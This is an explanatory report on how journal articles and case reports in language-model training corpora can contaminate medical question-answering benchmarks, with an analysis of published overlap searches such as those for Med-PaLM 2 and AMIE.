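# Contamination of medical benchmarks by journal articles in language model training data

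## Journal articles, medical question sets and the meaning of contamination

Language models first go through a long stage of training called pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across a large body of text, the pretraining corpus. The corpus usually includes web pages, books and code, and often scientific papers. Some developers follow this with continued pretraining, training the finished model further on text from one field, such as the articles listed in PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its developers collected no more text for it.

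Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers, and medical scores have become high. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. The best model scored 94.7% on questions from the US licensing examination, which human candidates pass with about 60%. However, Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a correct answer earns the same mark whether the model reasoned through the case, recognized the answer among the choices or remembered the question from training.

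Contamination occurs when training data contains material that gives away answers to a test, so that the score overstates the model's ability on new cases. Researchers build many medical benchmarks from published papers, and developers train models on some of the same papers, though the proportion varies by corpus. A model that names the right diagnosis may have worked it out from the findings, or it may have memorized the article that gave the diagnosis.

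### Questions from examinations

MedQA and MedMCQA avoid this problem because their questions come from examinations for doctors. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical tests, still includes both. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) describe MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* They gathered real and mock licensing questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, all free to read online. One question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urinating, whose urine contains white blood cells but grows nothing in culture. The answer is infection with *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the supporting facts are in *Harrison's*, a standard textbook. Two physicians checked 100 of the American questions against 18 textbooks and found enough information to answer 88. For the larger MedMCQA, described in a paper also called *MedMCQA*, Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) took 193,155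 questions from Indian entrance examinations for postgraduate training and from mock tests on open websites and in books, and supplied explanations of the answers.

The answer to such a question cannot be traced to a particular journal article. For *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prepared continued-pretraining text from PubMed and from PubMed Central (PMC), the US National Library of Medicine's archive of full-text articles. They could look up and delete the source articles for two benchmarks based on PubMed documents, but MedQA and MedMCQA had no source articles to delete.

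Exam questions can also leak through the websites that published them, because a pretraining corpus may include those pages along with the answers. Papers occasionally contain exam questions too. The paper that introduced MedQA includes two complete questions, with the correct option in bold.

### Questions from abstracts

PubMedQA is the clearest example of a benchmark whose answers are in the literature. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) found that some 760,000 articles in PubMed have a question for a title, and that about 120,000 of these have an abstract in labelled parts, often ending with the conclusions. In a test item, the title is the question, and the model reads the abstract without its conclusion. The hidden conclusion determines the label, which is yes, no or maybe. Two annotators labelled 1,000 items, one with the conclusion in view and the other without it. They discussed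 any disagreements and dropped items they could not agree on. Half of the 1,000 form the test set.

The question in one item, "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?", is the title of a 2011 paper about whether a cholesterol drug given before heart surgery prevents an irregular heartbeat afterwards. According to the context, the irregular heartbeat occurred in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others (p = 0.005). The conclusion is that the drug seems to help, so the label is yes. Any corpus that contains the whole abstract therefore contains the question and the context word for word, with the answer in the next sentence, and lacks only the label.

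On PubMedQA's test items, the annotator who worked without the conclusion got 78.0% right and the one who could read it got 90.4%, so the conclusion helped a human reader by about 12 points. These figures suggest that a model that retained every conclusion, and read it as well as the annotator did, would score around 90%. The best model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test scored 81.6%. Models have been exposed to PubMedQA's sources since the benchmark was released. The strongest baseline in the original paper was BioBERT, a small model with continued pretraining on PubMed abstracts and PMC articles. It scored 68.1%, so having the articles in its training data did not give it the answers.

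### Questions from case reports

A case report is a journal article that describes one patient's illness, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Doctors mostly write them about unusual cases, such as a rare disease or a common one that looked like something else. A related format, the clinicopathological conference (CPC), is designed for teaching. An expert reasons from the record of a real and difficult case towards a diagnosis, and the published version then reveals what the patient had. The best-known series runs in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), from Massachusetts General Hospital, where Richard Cabot introduced it in 1923. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes half a century of researchers trying diagnostic programs on such cases. Its benchmark, CPC-Bench, draws 47,648 questions from 7,102 CPCs and from the journal's image quizzes.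 Buckley, Conci and colleagues, who wrote the paper, acknowledge that the training data of the models they tested are unknown and may include some of the cases with their answers.

In *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) turned case reports that the *Journal of Medical Case Reports* published between 2012 and 2020 into 3,562 multiple-choice questions. They extracted the "case presentation" sections and used a language model to cut out the diagnosis and any treatment that followed it. When they checked 35 cleaned texts by hand, five still contained the diagnosis, so they ran a second pass in which they told the model which diagnosis to remove. To find wrong options, they compared the meaning of the true diagnosis with that of all 94,766 entries in a standard list of diagnostic codes. They skipped the closest entry, assuming it was the right answer under another name, and used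 the next three.

Here the article itself contains both the findings and the diagnosis, which is often in the title. *DiagnosisArena* (2025), another test of diagnostic reasoning, includes a check for this kind of contamination, on the ground that journal papers are often in pretraining data and models may have memorized specific cases.

### Test items, source articles and ordinary knowledge

Training data can thus reveal an answer in two quite different ways. Test-item exposure means that the training data included the test question itself, while source-article exposure means that they included the article the question was made from but not the question. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) call these "direct" and "derivative" in *Benchmark Contamination* and offer a usable rule for telling them apart. If keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure, it is test-item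 exposure, even where the question reached the corpus in paraphrase or translation. Otherwise, it is source-article exposure. By this rule, PubMedQA's abstracts count as source articles, although they contain the questions verbatim, and a private benchmark made from published case reports is "contaminated upon creation".

Angulo and colleagues found no earlier name for the derivative kind, which is a little surprising given how common it must be. One reason may be the way people set up the problem. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a broad definition, any leaked information that signals a correct label, but then treats the leaked text as a function *f*(*D*) of the test set *D*: someone copied, rephrased or reformatted the test. With a case report the derivation runs the other way, since the article came first and the test came out of it. Reporting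 has not caught up either. Angulo and colleagues had two coders go through 38 documents in which developers and researchers describe their evaluations. None reported fully on exposure to source material, and only four mentioned it. (The coders disagreed about a good deal, but not in a way that could have changed the zero.)

A model that answers the chlamydia question because many texts connect those findings with that infection has learned some medicine, which is no reason to discount its score. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, searches the web for test questions and likewise does not count a page as contamination if it holds only the knowledge behind an answer. This rule seems right for exam questions but is too lenient for questions from case reports, because a page classed as holding only that knowledge may be the report on the very patient in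 the question. A better test is whether what the model retained would help it answer questions about a different patient.

Whether prior access to an article counts as contamination depends largely on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Angulo and colleagues hold that it does only when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the ability the score is claimed to show. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes a variant of PubMedQA that withholds the context and requires the system to find its own evidence in the literature. If the claim is only that the system can apply the literature to a question, already knowing the relevant abstract hardly undermines the result. In the original version, the claim is that the system can reason from the results it is given, so the same knowledge invalidates the test.

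### Why the source article is harder to deal with

Suppose a journal publishes a case report that begins, "A 61-year-old piano tuner presented with a four-month history of progressive hoarseness." The cause is an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of the aorta where it arches over the heart. A benchmark designer rewrites the report as a multiple-choice question: "A man of 61, who tunes pianos, has been losing his voice since the spring. He has had high blood pressure for years, his left vocal cord does not move, and an X-ray shows a broad shadow above the heart. Is the cause a lung tumour, a thyroid tumour, a viral infection of the nerve or an aneurysm of the aortic arch?"

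One can answer the question by reasoning. The nerve to the left vocal cord loops under the aortic arch on its way to the larynx, so a bulge in the arch can damage it. The blood pressure and the X-ray both fit this explanation, though a lung tumour is also plausible. The mention of a piano has no diagnostic value, but it may be enough to identify one article among millions.

A search for shared text would miss this. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a typical measure, the share of a test question's 50-character strings that occur anywhere in the corpus. A question is "dirty" at 80% or more and "clean" below 20%. If the corpus holds the abstract about statins, the PubMedQA item would be dirty. The piano tuner question would be clean, because it shares no string of that length with the opening of the report. CUPCase lies in between, because its makers removed the diagnosis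 but otherwise kept much of the original wording. Rewriting a case therefore hides the exposure from the search without undoing it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in programming. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, they collected training texts that were equivalent in content to programming problems in two benchmarks but worded differently, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

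The other difficulty is that journal articles are legitimate training data. A developer can delete a leaked exam question without losing anything of medical value. Deleting all case reports would also protect the benchmarks, but it would probably reduce the model's medical knowledge, because case reports are one way doctors learn what rare diseases look like.

*RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, defends benchmarks made from public articles. It argues that prior exposure to a paper is not enough by itself to answer questions that require evidence from several sections, just as having once skimmed a paper is not enough for a researcher to understand it. This argument is persuasive for such questions but weak for diagnosis questions, where the answer is a phrase of a few words that the article is likely to repeat many times.

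### Cases near the border

Suppose a model has retained nothing about a patient except that a certain rare disease once appeared with a certain sign. If many texts make the connection, this is ordinary knowledge. If only the source article does, the model has memorized a particular fact, and source-article exposure has occurred. The fact is still true and would help with the next patient who has the same sign. The model's score on the question is a fair measure of how well it knows the literature, but it overestimates how well the model will do with a presentation that nobody has described yet, because there will be no report to draw on.

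Suppose that a newspaper ran a story about the piano tuner, and that the corpus contains the story but neither the journal article nor the test question. Neither definition strictly applies. Hiding the benchmark would not have kept the story out of the corpus, so under the rule about secrecy the case belongs with source-article exposure. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes between verbatim test items, paraphrases, source documents and later discussion of a benchmark, because these inflate scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees. A news story is less detailed than a source document, and its effect may well be weaker. It is also easy to overlook, since a developer can delete an article by its PubMed number and leave the story in the corpus. Similarly, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), removing exact test questions leaves behind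 paraphrases and discussions that still point to the answer.

A corpus can also contain a question without its answer. This often happens with PubMedQA, because its questions are article titles, which are printed in every reference list that cites the articles. The title exposes the test question but does not reveal the answer. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, ranks exposure to unlabelled test data as less severe than exposure to test data with labels, and Xu and colleagues likewise report whether the answer appeared alongside the question. However, a corpus can include the question and the answer from separate sources. The official answers to MedMCQA's test set are not public, but the questions come from real examinations going back to 1991, and a revision website may have published its own answers long ago.

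### Comparing a model with physicians

An inflated score is most likely to mislead people who compare it with a physician's. Let *r* be the share of questions on which a model recalls the right answer, and *a* its accuracy on the rest. Its score is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*, which is too high by *r*(1 − *a*) if *a* is also its accuracy on new cases. Suppose physicians solve 55% of a set of hard cases and the model would solve 50% without recall. If it recalls the answers to one case in five, it scores 60% and appears to outperform them. If it could have solved 90% without recall, the same amount of recall would add only two points. Contamination therefore inflates scores most when the cases are hardest for the model, and CPCs are meant to present difficult cases.

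The best score on PubMedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test was 81.6%, 3.6 points above the 78.0% of the annotator who worked without the conclusions. By a rough calculation, a model that reasoned exactly as well as this annotator and also recalled the conclusions of about three articles in ten would have the same lead. Partial recall could therefore account for the whole difference, although nothing here shows that it did for any model. The human score also comes from a single medical trainee.

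Other results are ambiguous for the same reason. Perets and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose the right diagnosis in 87.9% of their cases, and in 76.8% when given only the first fifth of each text. They take this as a sign that such models could help with early diagnosis. But a model that recognized a published case from its opening lines would do just as well, and so might one that relied on a difference in wording between the options. The right option is worded as in the case report, while the wrong ones are entries from a code book, so "Gorlin syndrome" appears beside "Kearns-Sayre syndrome, right eye".

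Physicians can have read the case too, of course, especially if it appeared in the NEJM. But an investigator can ask them.

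## Which journal articles training corpora contain

Some developers publish their training corpora or list what went into them. These corpora contain millions of medical articles, including many case reports of the kind that benchmark designers use. The companies behind the strongest models disclose much less.

### Documented corpora

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) built an early example, *The Pile*, by combining 22 sources into 825 GiB of English text. They added PMC hoping it would help with medical applications, and it became the second-largest part of the training mix, after web pages. They also added abstracts from PubMed, whose coverage goes back to 1946. PMC's articles are mostly more recent, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required the researchers it funds to deposit their papers there only since 2008. One full pass over the Pile included the PMC articles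 and the PubMed abstracts twice each.

Many later corpora draw on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. In *S2ORC*, Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019) used it to assemble a collection of 81.1 million papers, with full text for 8.1 million open-access ones. By the May 2026 release, the collection had grown to 15.7 million full-text papers, according to *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026). Medicine is by far the largest field, with about four million of these papers (25.6%).

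Soldaini and Lo (2023) cleaned S2ORC for training and called the result *peS2o*. Its second version has 8.2 million full texts and 30.6 million records with only a title and abstract. They removed full texts of fewer than 500 words, which excludes the shortest case reports, and everything published before 1970, which excludes the first decades of the NEJM's CPCs. They also removed tables and reference lists from the full texts. *peS2o* became the scientific part of *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, which are the words and word fragments that models process.

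In 2025 two corpora gave scientific papers much more weight. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built one of them, described in *The Common Pile v0.1*, to test whether developers could train a good model on public-domain and openly licensed text alone. They kept the 6.3 million peS2o papers that had suitable licences, 2.4 million of them in medicine, and took another 4.1 million papers from PMC. They excluded articles whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation.

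The other corpus is Dolma 3, the training data for the open model Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's developers replaced peS2o with their own crawl of academic sites and paper repositories, which collected 238 million PDFs up to December 2024. About 108 million remained after they removed duplicates, non-English documents, and documents that contained private information or consisted largely of tables or numbers. The privacy filter targeted documents that link medical details to a specific person but spared types of document intended for the public, so published case reports should have passed.

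| Corpus | Scholarly part | Size | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Gao and colleagues) | PMC articles | 90 GiB | 14.4% |
| | PubMed abstracts | 19 GiB | 3.1% |
| Dolma (Soldaini and colleagues) | Semantic Scholar papers and abstracts | 38.8 million documents | 2.3% |
| Common Pile, as mixed for training (Kandpal and colleagues) | peS2o papers | 6.1 million documents | 27.4% |
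| | PMC articles | 3.8 million documents | 3.7% |
| Dolma 3, as mixed for training (*Olmo 3*) | Academic PDFs | 83.8 million documents | 13.6% |

These shares leave out any journal text in the web part of each corpus. But not every academic PDF is a journal article.

Developers also reuse each other's collections. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose training data includes text from the pool behind Dolma 3. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a corpus that combines peS2o with the reusable part of PMC, including articles whose licences forbid commercial use. An article in one open corpus is therefore likely to end up in others.

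Case reports are a small part of these corpora, but developers have reason to seek them out. *A Large-Scale Vision-Language Dataset Derived from Open Scientific Literature* (2025) lists case studies among the six million articles in PMC's Open Access subset, the part that others may reuse. *Biomed-Enriched* (2025) extracts two million paragraphs about clinical cases from PubMed articles so that developers can train on them. In a preliminary experiment, giving clinical text more weight during continued pretraining raised a model's performance on a test of professional medicine by 5%. The *Journal of Medical Case Reports*, the source of CUPCase's questions, publishes under open licences, so its articles were eligible for every corpus in the table.

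### What the leading laboratories disclose

The developers of the strongest models publish no comparable breakdown. Soldaini and colleagues complained in 2024 that makers of proprietary models often withheld even the size of their corpora. Two laws have since forced some disclosure. One of them, California's AB 2013, has required developers to publish documentation of their training data since January 2026. The law firm Goodwin reported in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published documentation, but that neither had identified specific datasets.

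The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content. In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for it, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks later, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, both came with only a very brief description of their training data, with far less detail than the template requires.

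Summaries have since appeared, though often in places that are hard to find. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing. Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI had all published some, but AIAL found several of these almost by accident. AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists models for which the lab could find no summary, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

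A public summary cannot list millions of articles. If it named PMC as a source, an evaluator could assume that the model had probably trained on most open-access case reports, but could not check whether it had trained on a particular one. With Dolma 3 or the Common Pile, anyone can search the corpus for a specific article.

### How one case enters several times

Suppose the report on the piano tuner with the aneurysm appeared in an open-access journal. The abstract goes into PubMed and Semantic Scholar. The full text goes into PMC as a structured file and onto the journal's website as a web page and a PDF. If the authors posted a preprint, that adds another version with slightly different wording.

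A single corpus can contain several versions of the same article. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a corpus that uses the body text of papers from S2ORC and, as a separate source, all the abstracts available in Semantic Scholar. A paper found in both sources would appear as two documents. There may also be a copy in another language. For *The Word and the Way* (2026), a study of German medical models, researchers built a set of about 90,000 documents from PMC, some originally in German and others translated.

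Other people may then retell the case in a hospital press release, an online quiz for medical students, or a lecture slide. Documented corpora include the kinds of sources where these retellings could appear. Besides papers and web pages, the Common Pile includes news sites, collections of textbooks and lecture notes, and transcripts of about a million YouTube videos. Most case reports are probably never retold this widely, but a memorable one from a well-known series might be.

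Articles that cite a case report are a more common route. When doctors report an unusual case, they often review earlier ones, and a later paper on hoarseness might devote one line of a table to the piano tuner: man, 61, left vocal cord paralysis, aneurysm of the aortic arch. That line has about all the information needed to answer the question. The reference list may also give the diagnosis, in the title of the original report. Cleaning can remove this information. The peS2o rules remove tables and reference lists, and *ModernELECTRA* also dropped reference lists from PMC articles, but Dolma 3 usually keeps tables.

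### Why removing duplicates leaves most copies in place

Developers remove duplicate documents mainly because repetition makes training less efficient. The simplest method computes a hash, a short code derived from the text, for each document and keeps only one document from each group that shares a hash. For Dolma 3, this reduced the number of web pages from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. But changing a single character changes the hash, so the method keeps both versions of a preprint that differ only by a corrected typo.

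Methods for finding near-duplicates break each document into short overlapping sequences of words and measure how many sequences two documents share. For the PDFs in Dolma 3, the developers used settings that target pairs with at least 75% similarity, which removed only about 2% of the PDFs. A 250-word abstract that appears word for word in a 4,000-word article would share about 250 of the article's 4,000 sequences, a similarity of around 6%, so both would stay. A press summary or a quiz question would share even less with the article. The developers also deduplicated web pages and PDFs separately, so an article could survive once in each form.

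An added step for web pages removes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, while leaving at least one copy. It would remove extra copies of an abstract pasted unchanged into several websites, but not paraphrases of the abstract.

Even two full texts of the same article can remain in the Common Pile after deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues compared documents across all their sources and treated two as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Changing one word alters up to 20 of these sequences, so about 20 scattered differences in a 4,000-word article are enough for both versions to be kept. The peS2o and PMC versions of an article probably differ by more than that, because software extracted the peS2o text from a PDF, without tables or references, and the PMC text from a structured file.

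The published counts support this. All the filters together removed about 416,000 documents from the two sources, so the comparison can have removed a duplicate from at most that many pairs. The sources probably share millions of articles, since both consist of openly licensed papers and contain many on medicine. The training mix included peS2o six times and PMC once, so an article with a copy in each source would appear seven times, or 14 times in the longer of the two training runs. Such repetition makes a model more likely to memorize a text.

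Spiesberger and colleagues found that reworded test questions also remained widespread in Olmo 3's training data, despite its developers' efforts to remove them. The researchers recommend using a small open model, rather than a fixed similarity threshold, to judge whether two items are equivalent.

### Paywalled articles

Articles behind a paywall can still end up in training data. This matters most for the CPCs, because the NEJM is a subscription journal. Some crawlers stop at paywalls, including the one that collected the PDFs for Dolma 3, but paywalled articles can get into a corpus in several other ways. The evidence for these varies.

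The abstract of a paywalled article is usually free. The original S2ORC had full text for only a tenth of its papers, but it included abstracts for many of the rest. If the abstract of a case report names the diagnosis, a corpus that contains only the abstract still contains the answer a benchmark would ask for.

Free copies of the full text are also common. *The Word and the Way* notes that many of the more than ten million articles in PMC are under copyright and come from subscription journals. Anyone can read them, but their licences do not allow the same reuse as the Open Access subset. Training only on that subset excludes these articles, as *ModernELECTRA* did deliberately, but a broader web crawl may include them. Authors and universities also post copies, and the crawler for Dolma 3 started from academic sites and paper repositories, where such copies would be. Some copies carry the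 wrong licence, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They excluded OpenAlex, a large index of research papers, because they did not trust its licence information.

A developer can also pay for access to journal articles. Maynard writes in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that a model card, the document that accompanies a new model, typically describes the training data as a mix of public information, licensed data and data from the company's own teams. The licensed data could come from a journal publisher, but it could equally be news or photographs, so this wording is not evidence that any particular journal was included.

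The last route is through shadow libraries, which distribute pirated copies. The clearest documented case is the Pile, for which Gao and colleagues took 12% of the training mix from Books3, a set of books copied from a private file-sharing site. Soldaini and colleagues left Books3 out of Dolma because it was at the centre of copyright lawsuits, and they note that the developers of LLaMA, Meta's first open model, had also used it. Developers have therefore trained on pirated text, which may have included medical textbooks, but this does not establish that they used pirated journal articles.

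A paywall is weak evidence that a model has not seen an article. The evidence is strongest for a corpus like Dolma 3, whose developers say how they collected their text, but even there it suggests only that the publisher's own copy is missing. It should be considered much weaker for a model with undisclosed training data, especially as text from the NEJM has turned up in Google's training data. Free copies and retellings of a case also accumulate over time, especially if the case is well known.

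### Clinical terms in open corpora

An article's presence in a corpus does not show how much a model learned from it. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) studied the related question of where models pick up the shorthand that doctors use in patients' notes. They used CASI, an existing set of 5,887 snippets from clinical notes, and wrote MedLingo, a set of 100 questions about abbreviations in discharge notes from one hospital. They then looked for the abbreviations in three open corpora (Dolma, C4 and RedPajama).

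Simple counts of an abbreviation would be misleading because "CA", for example, can mean cancer or California. Jia and colleagues first counted the documents that contained both an abbreviation and its expansion. They sampled up to 500 of these, asked GPT-4o how many used the abbreviation in the medical sense, and scaled the total by that proportion. For MedLingo, they also made an estimate from documents that contained only the abbreviation, and used the larger of the two.

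Dolma had about 204,000 documents in which "GBM" meant glioblastoma, a brain tumour, but only 12 in which "AVSS" meant "afebrile, vital signs stable". In the hospital's notes, "AVSS" appeared 10,766 times and "GBM" 1,824 times. Across the MedLingo terms, frequency in the notes was only weakly correlated with frequency in Dolma (a correlation of 0.15).

Models were generally more accurate on terms that appeared more often in the corpus. On CASI, the correlation between a term's estimated count and a model's accuracy on it ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across models, or from 0.44 to 0.66 with unadjusted counts. Larger models did better on rare terms. In the LLaMA family, whose four sizes were trained on the same corpus, accuracy on MedLingo rose from 54% for the smallest model to 71% for the largest. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data are unknown, answered the question about "AVSS" correctly.

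Models tended to repeat a disputed medical claim, such as that magnets relieve arthritis, when a large share of the documents that took a position on the claim supported it. The number of supporting documents was a weaker predictor.

Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the Dolma documents by type. Research publications were the largest group, but for a typical term they made up only 46% of the documents on CASI and 33% on MedLingo. The rest came from sources such as commercial health sites, medical encyclopedias, blogs and patient forums. The mix varied widely by term. Research publications made up 96% of the documents that used "DLP" for dyslipidemia, while patient forums made up 56% of those that used "BM" for breast milk. Deleting every journal article would therefore leave much of this vocabulary in the corpus, and a model that knows it may have learned it from other sources.

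Me-LLaMA, a medical version of Llama 2, had continued pretraining on notes from the database that supplied MedLingo's abbreviations. It scored 84% on MedLingo, against 61% for the model it was based on. Training on these notes is much like training on a benchmark's source articles, but it hardly invalidates the score, because knowing what "AVSS" means is just as useful with other patients.

The correlations are also hard to apply to case reports. Common terms may be easier for other reasons, and many of the documents were near-copies of one another, which makes the counts less reliable. OLMo, the only model in the study known to have trained on Dolma, failed on "AVSS" even though 12 documents in Dolma gave the abbreviation with its meaning. This suggests that a dozen mentions can be too few for a small model, and many case reports probably have fewer. The failures of the models trained on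 C4 and RedPajama are not evidence on this point, since neither corpus had any such document. However, a case report repeats its diagnosis and surrounds it with distinctive details, and the models in the study were small or old by current standards. Jia and colleagues did not test diagnosis, and they leave to future work whether a corpus can be used to tell if a model is reasoning about a case or remembering it.

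## Searches of training data for test questions and case reports

Researchers with access to a training corpus can run an overlap search, in which software looks for long strings of text that occur in both the corpus and a benchmark. A match is good evidence that the corpus contained that part of the benchmark, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it didn't, especially when the questions come from journal articles.

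### How the search works

Researchers first choose the text to search for. For an exam question, this may be the question alone or the question with its options and answer. For a case report, it is usually the presentation, which is the description of the patient's illness given to the model in the test. The software extracts every string of a fixed length from this text, moving along one character at a time, and looks up each string in an index of the corpus. A presentation of 6,600 characters yields about 6,100 overlapping strings of 512 characters. Under the simplest rule, an item counts as overlapping if any one of its strings appears in any document. The researchers can then compare the model's accuracy on overlapping items with its accuracy on the rest.

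The results depend heavily on the length of the string searched for. Researchers have used 512 characters (about 80 words), 120 characters (about 19 words) and 13 words. Searches for short strings find more copies but also more coincidental matches. For example, many otherwise unrelated papers contain the 13 words "There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups with respect to". Searches for long strings avoid these matches but miss copies with small changes. Changing one character in the middle of a 1,000-character question leaves no intact string of 512 characters.

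Researchers must also decide whether to search for the answer options along with the question. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) searched the training data of Med-PaLM 2, an early medical model from Google, for the text of test questions but left out the answer options. Websites format and order the options differently, so a search that included them would have missed some copies. The drawback is that a page with the question but no answer also counts as a match.

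### Who can run one

Usually only the developer of a leading model can search its training data. Even models that anyone can download often come without their training data. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* describes a test of such models on 1,933 case reports from Eurorad, an online collection of radiology cases. The researchers could not rule out that some models had trained on the reports, because the developers had not disclosed enough about the training data.

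Teams that adapt someone else's model can search only the data they added. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, report "negligible overlap" between their training and evaluation sets. They took their training questions from the training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA and from the automatically labelled part of PubMedQA. But they started from Qwen2.5, and their finding does not cover the corpus on which Alibaba had already trained that model.

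### NEJM cases in Google's training data

Google researchers have searched for CPCs in the pretraining corpus of PaLM 2, the company's main language model in 2023. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested a medical version of PaLM 2, later named AMIE, on 302 CPCs that the NEJM published between 2013 and 2023. Their additional medical training included no NEJM cases, but the pretraining corpus could already have contained some.

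A case counted as overlapping if the corpus contained at least 512 consecutive characters of its text. Fifty-one cases (16.9%) overlapped, none of them from 2022 or 2023, so the NEJM's paywall had not kept all of its case texts out of the corpus. About one in five of the cases from before 2022 overlapped. At that rate, about 14 of the later cases should have matched, so Google had probably collected most of the corpus before those cases appeared. A match does not show that the corpus also contained the diagnosis, because a free preview of an article might contain only the start of the presentation.

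AMIE read each presentation and listed ten possible diagnoses. Top-10 accuracy is the share of cases with the right diagnosis anywhere on the list, and top-1 accuracy is the share with it in first place. The results below are from the *Nature* version, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). Its main text leaves out the 512-character rule and the count of 51.

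| Set, as the paper labels it | Stated number of cases | AMIE, top-1 | AMIE, top-10 | Unassisted physicians, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 302 | 29.2% | 59.1% | 33.6% |
| No overlap | 56 | 35.4% | 55.4% | 34.6% |
| Partial overlap | 249 | 29.9% | 61.4% | 33.1% |

If contamination had helped AMIE, one would expect its accuracy to be lower on the "no overlap" set than on the full set. Its top-10 accuracy was 3.7 percentage points lower, but its top-1 accuracy was 6.2 points higher. Each difference amounts to about four cases at most.

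The stated size of this set, 56 cases, is almost certainly wrong. With 56 cases, 19 correct answers would give 33.9% and 20 would give 35.7%, so the reported 35.4% is impossible. All eight percentages the paper reports for the set fit 65 cases, and only one fits 56. The paper's counts by year, 39 cases from 2022 and 26 from 2023, also add up to 65. The set therefore seems to consist of the cases from 2022 and 2023, rather than all 251 cases without a match. The comparison would then be between newer cases and the whole collection, which may differ in more than overlap.

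The "partial overlap" set, new in the journal version, has a similar problem. The two subsets add up to 305 cases, more than the full set. AMIE's top-1 accuracy is also higher in both than overall, which could not happen if they divided the full set between them. Three of the eight percentages do not fit 249 cases, but all eight fit 251. The row is probably mislabeled and shows the 251 cases in which the search found no match.

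### How much recall could have added

By a rough estimate from these figures, recall added at most about 8 points to AMIE's top-10 accuracy of 59.1%. This assumes that AMIE solved all 51 matched cases by recall, and that without recall it would have solved them at the same rate as the remaining cases. The matched cases then account for 16.9 points of its accuracy, and its accuracy on the remaining cases was (0.591 − 0.169) / 0.831, or about 51%. Without recall, its overall accuracy would also have been about 51%.

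This calculation assumes that the matched cases were no harder for AMIE than the others. If AMIE would have failed all the matched cases without recall, recall added the full 16.9 points. Without recall, AMIE would have scored 42.2%, which is above the 33.6% of unassisted physicians but below the 44.5% of physicians who could use the internet and reference works.

A more important assumption is that the search found every exposure. AMIE's accuracy without recall would fall to 44.5% if it had recalled the answers to about 79 cases (26%), only 28 more than the search found. It would fall to the level of the unassisted physicians if AMIE had recalled the answers to about 116 cases.

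The last row of the table allows a better estimate, if it does show the cases without a match. AMIE would then have listed the right diagnosis in 61.4% of the 251 unmatched cases, or 154. It did so in 177 cases overall, which leaves 23 of the 51 matched cases, or 45%. AMIE thus did worse on cases that were partly in its training data. The matched cases do not seem to have been harder, because by the same subtraction unassisted physicians solved about 36% of them and 33% of the others. With only 51 matched cases, some of the gap may be chance. But even if all 23 correct diagnoses came from recall, they added less than 8 percentage points to AMIE's score.

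Long passages of a case in the corpus helped AMIE so little that it would be surprising if undetected, looser retellings had helped much more. A large contribution from them is still possible, because a retelling may state the diagnosis where a partial copy omits it. These figures also concern a 2023 model, and newer models may retain more.

### Exam questions and abstracts in the same corpus

Earlier in 2023, Singhal and colleagues searched the PaLM 2 corpus for the questions from nine test sets: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and six subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They counted a question as overlapping if a document contained the whole question or at least 512 consecutive characters of it. In the table, a positive difference means that Med-PaLM 2 did better on overlapping questions. Singhal and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.

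| Test set | Overlapping questions | Accuracy with overlap | Accuracy without overlap | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 91.7% | 85.3% | +6.3 |
| PubMedQA | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 66.7% | 74.1% | −7.4 |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21.4%) | 75.0% | 70.5% | +4.6 |
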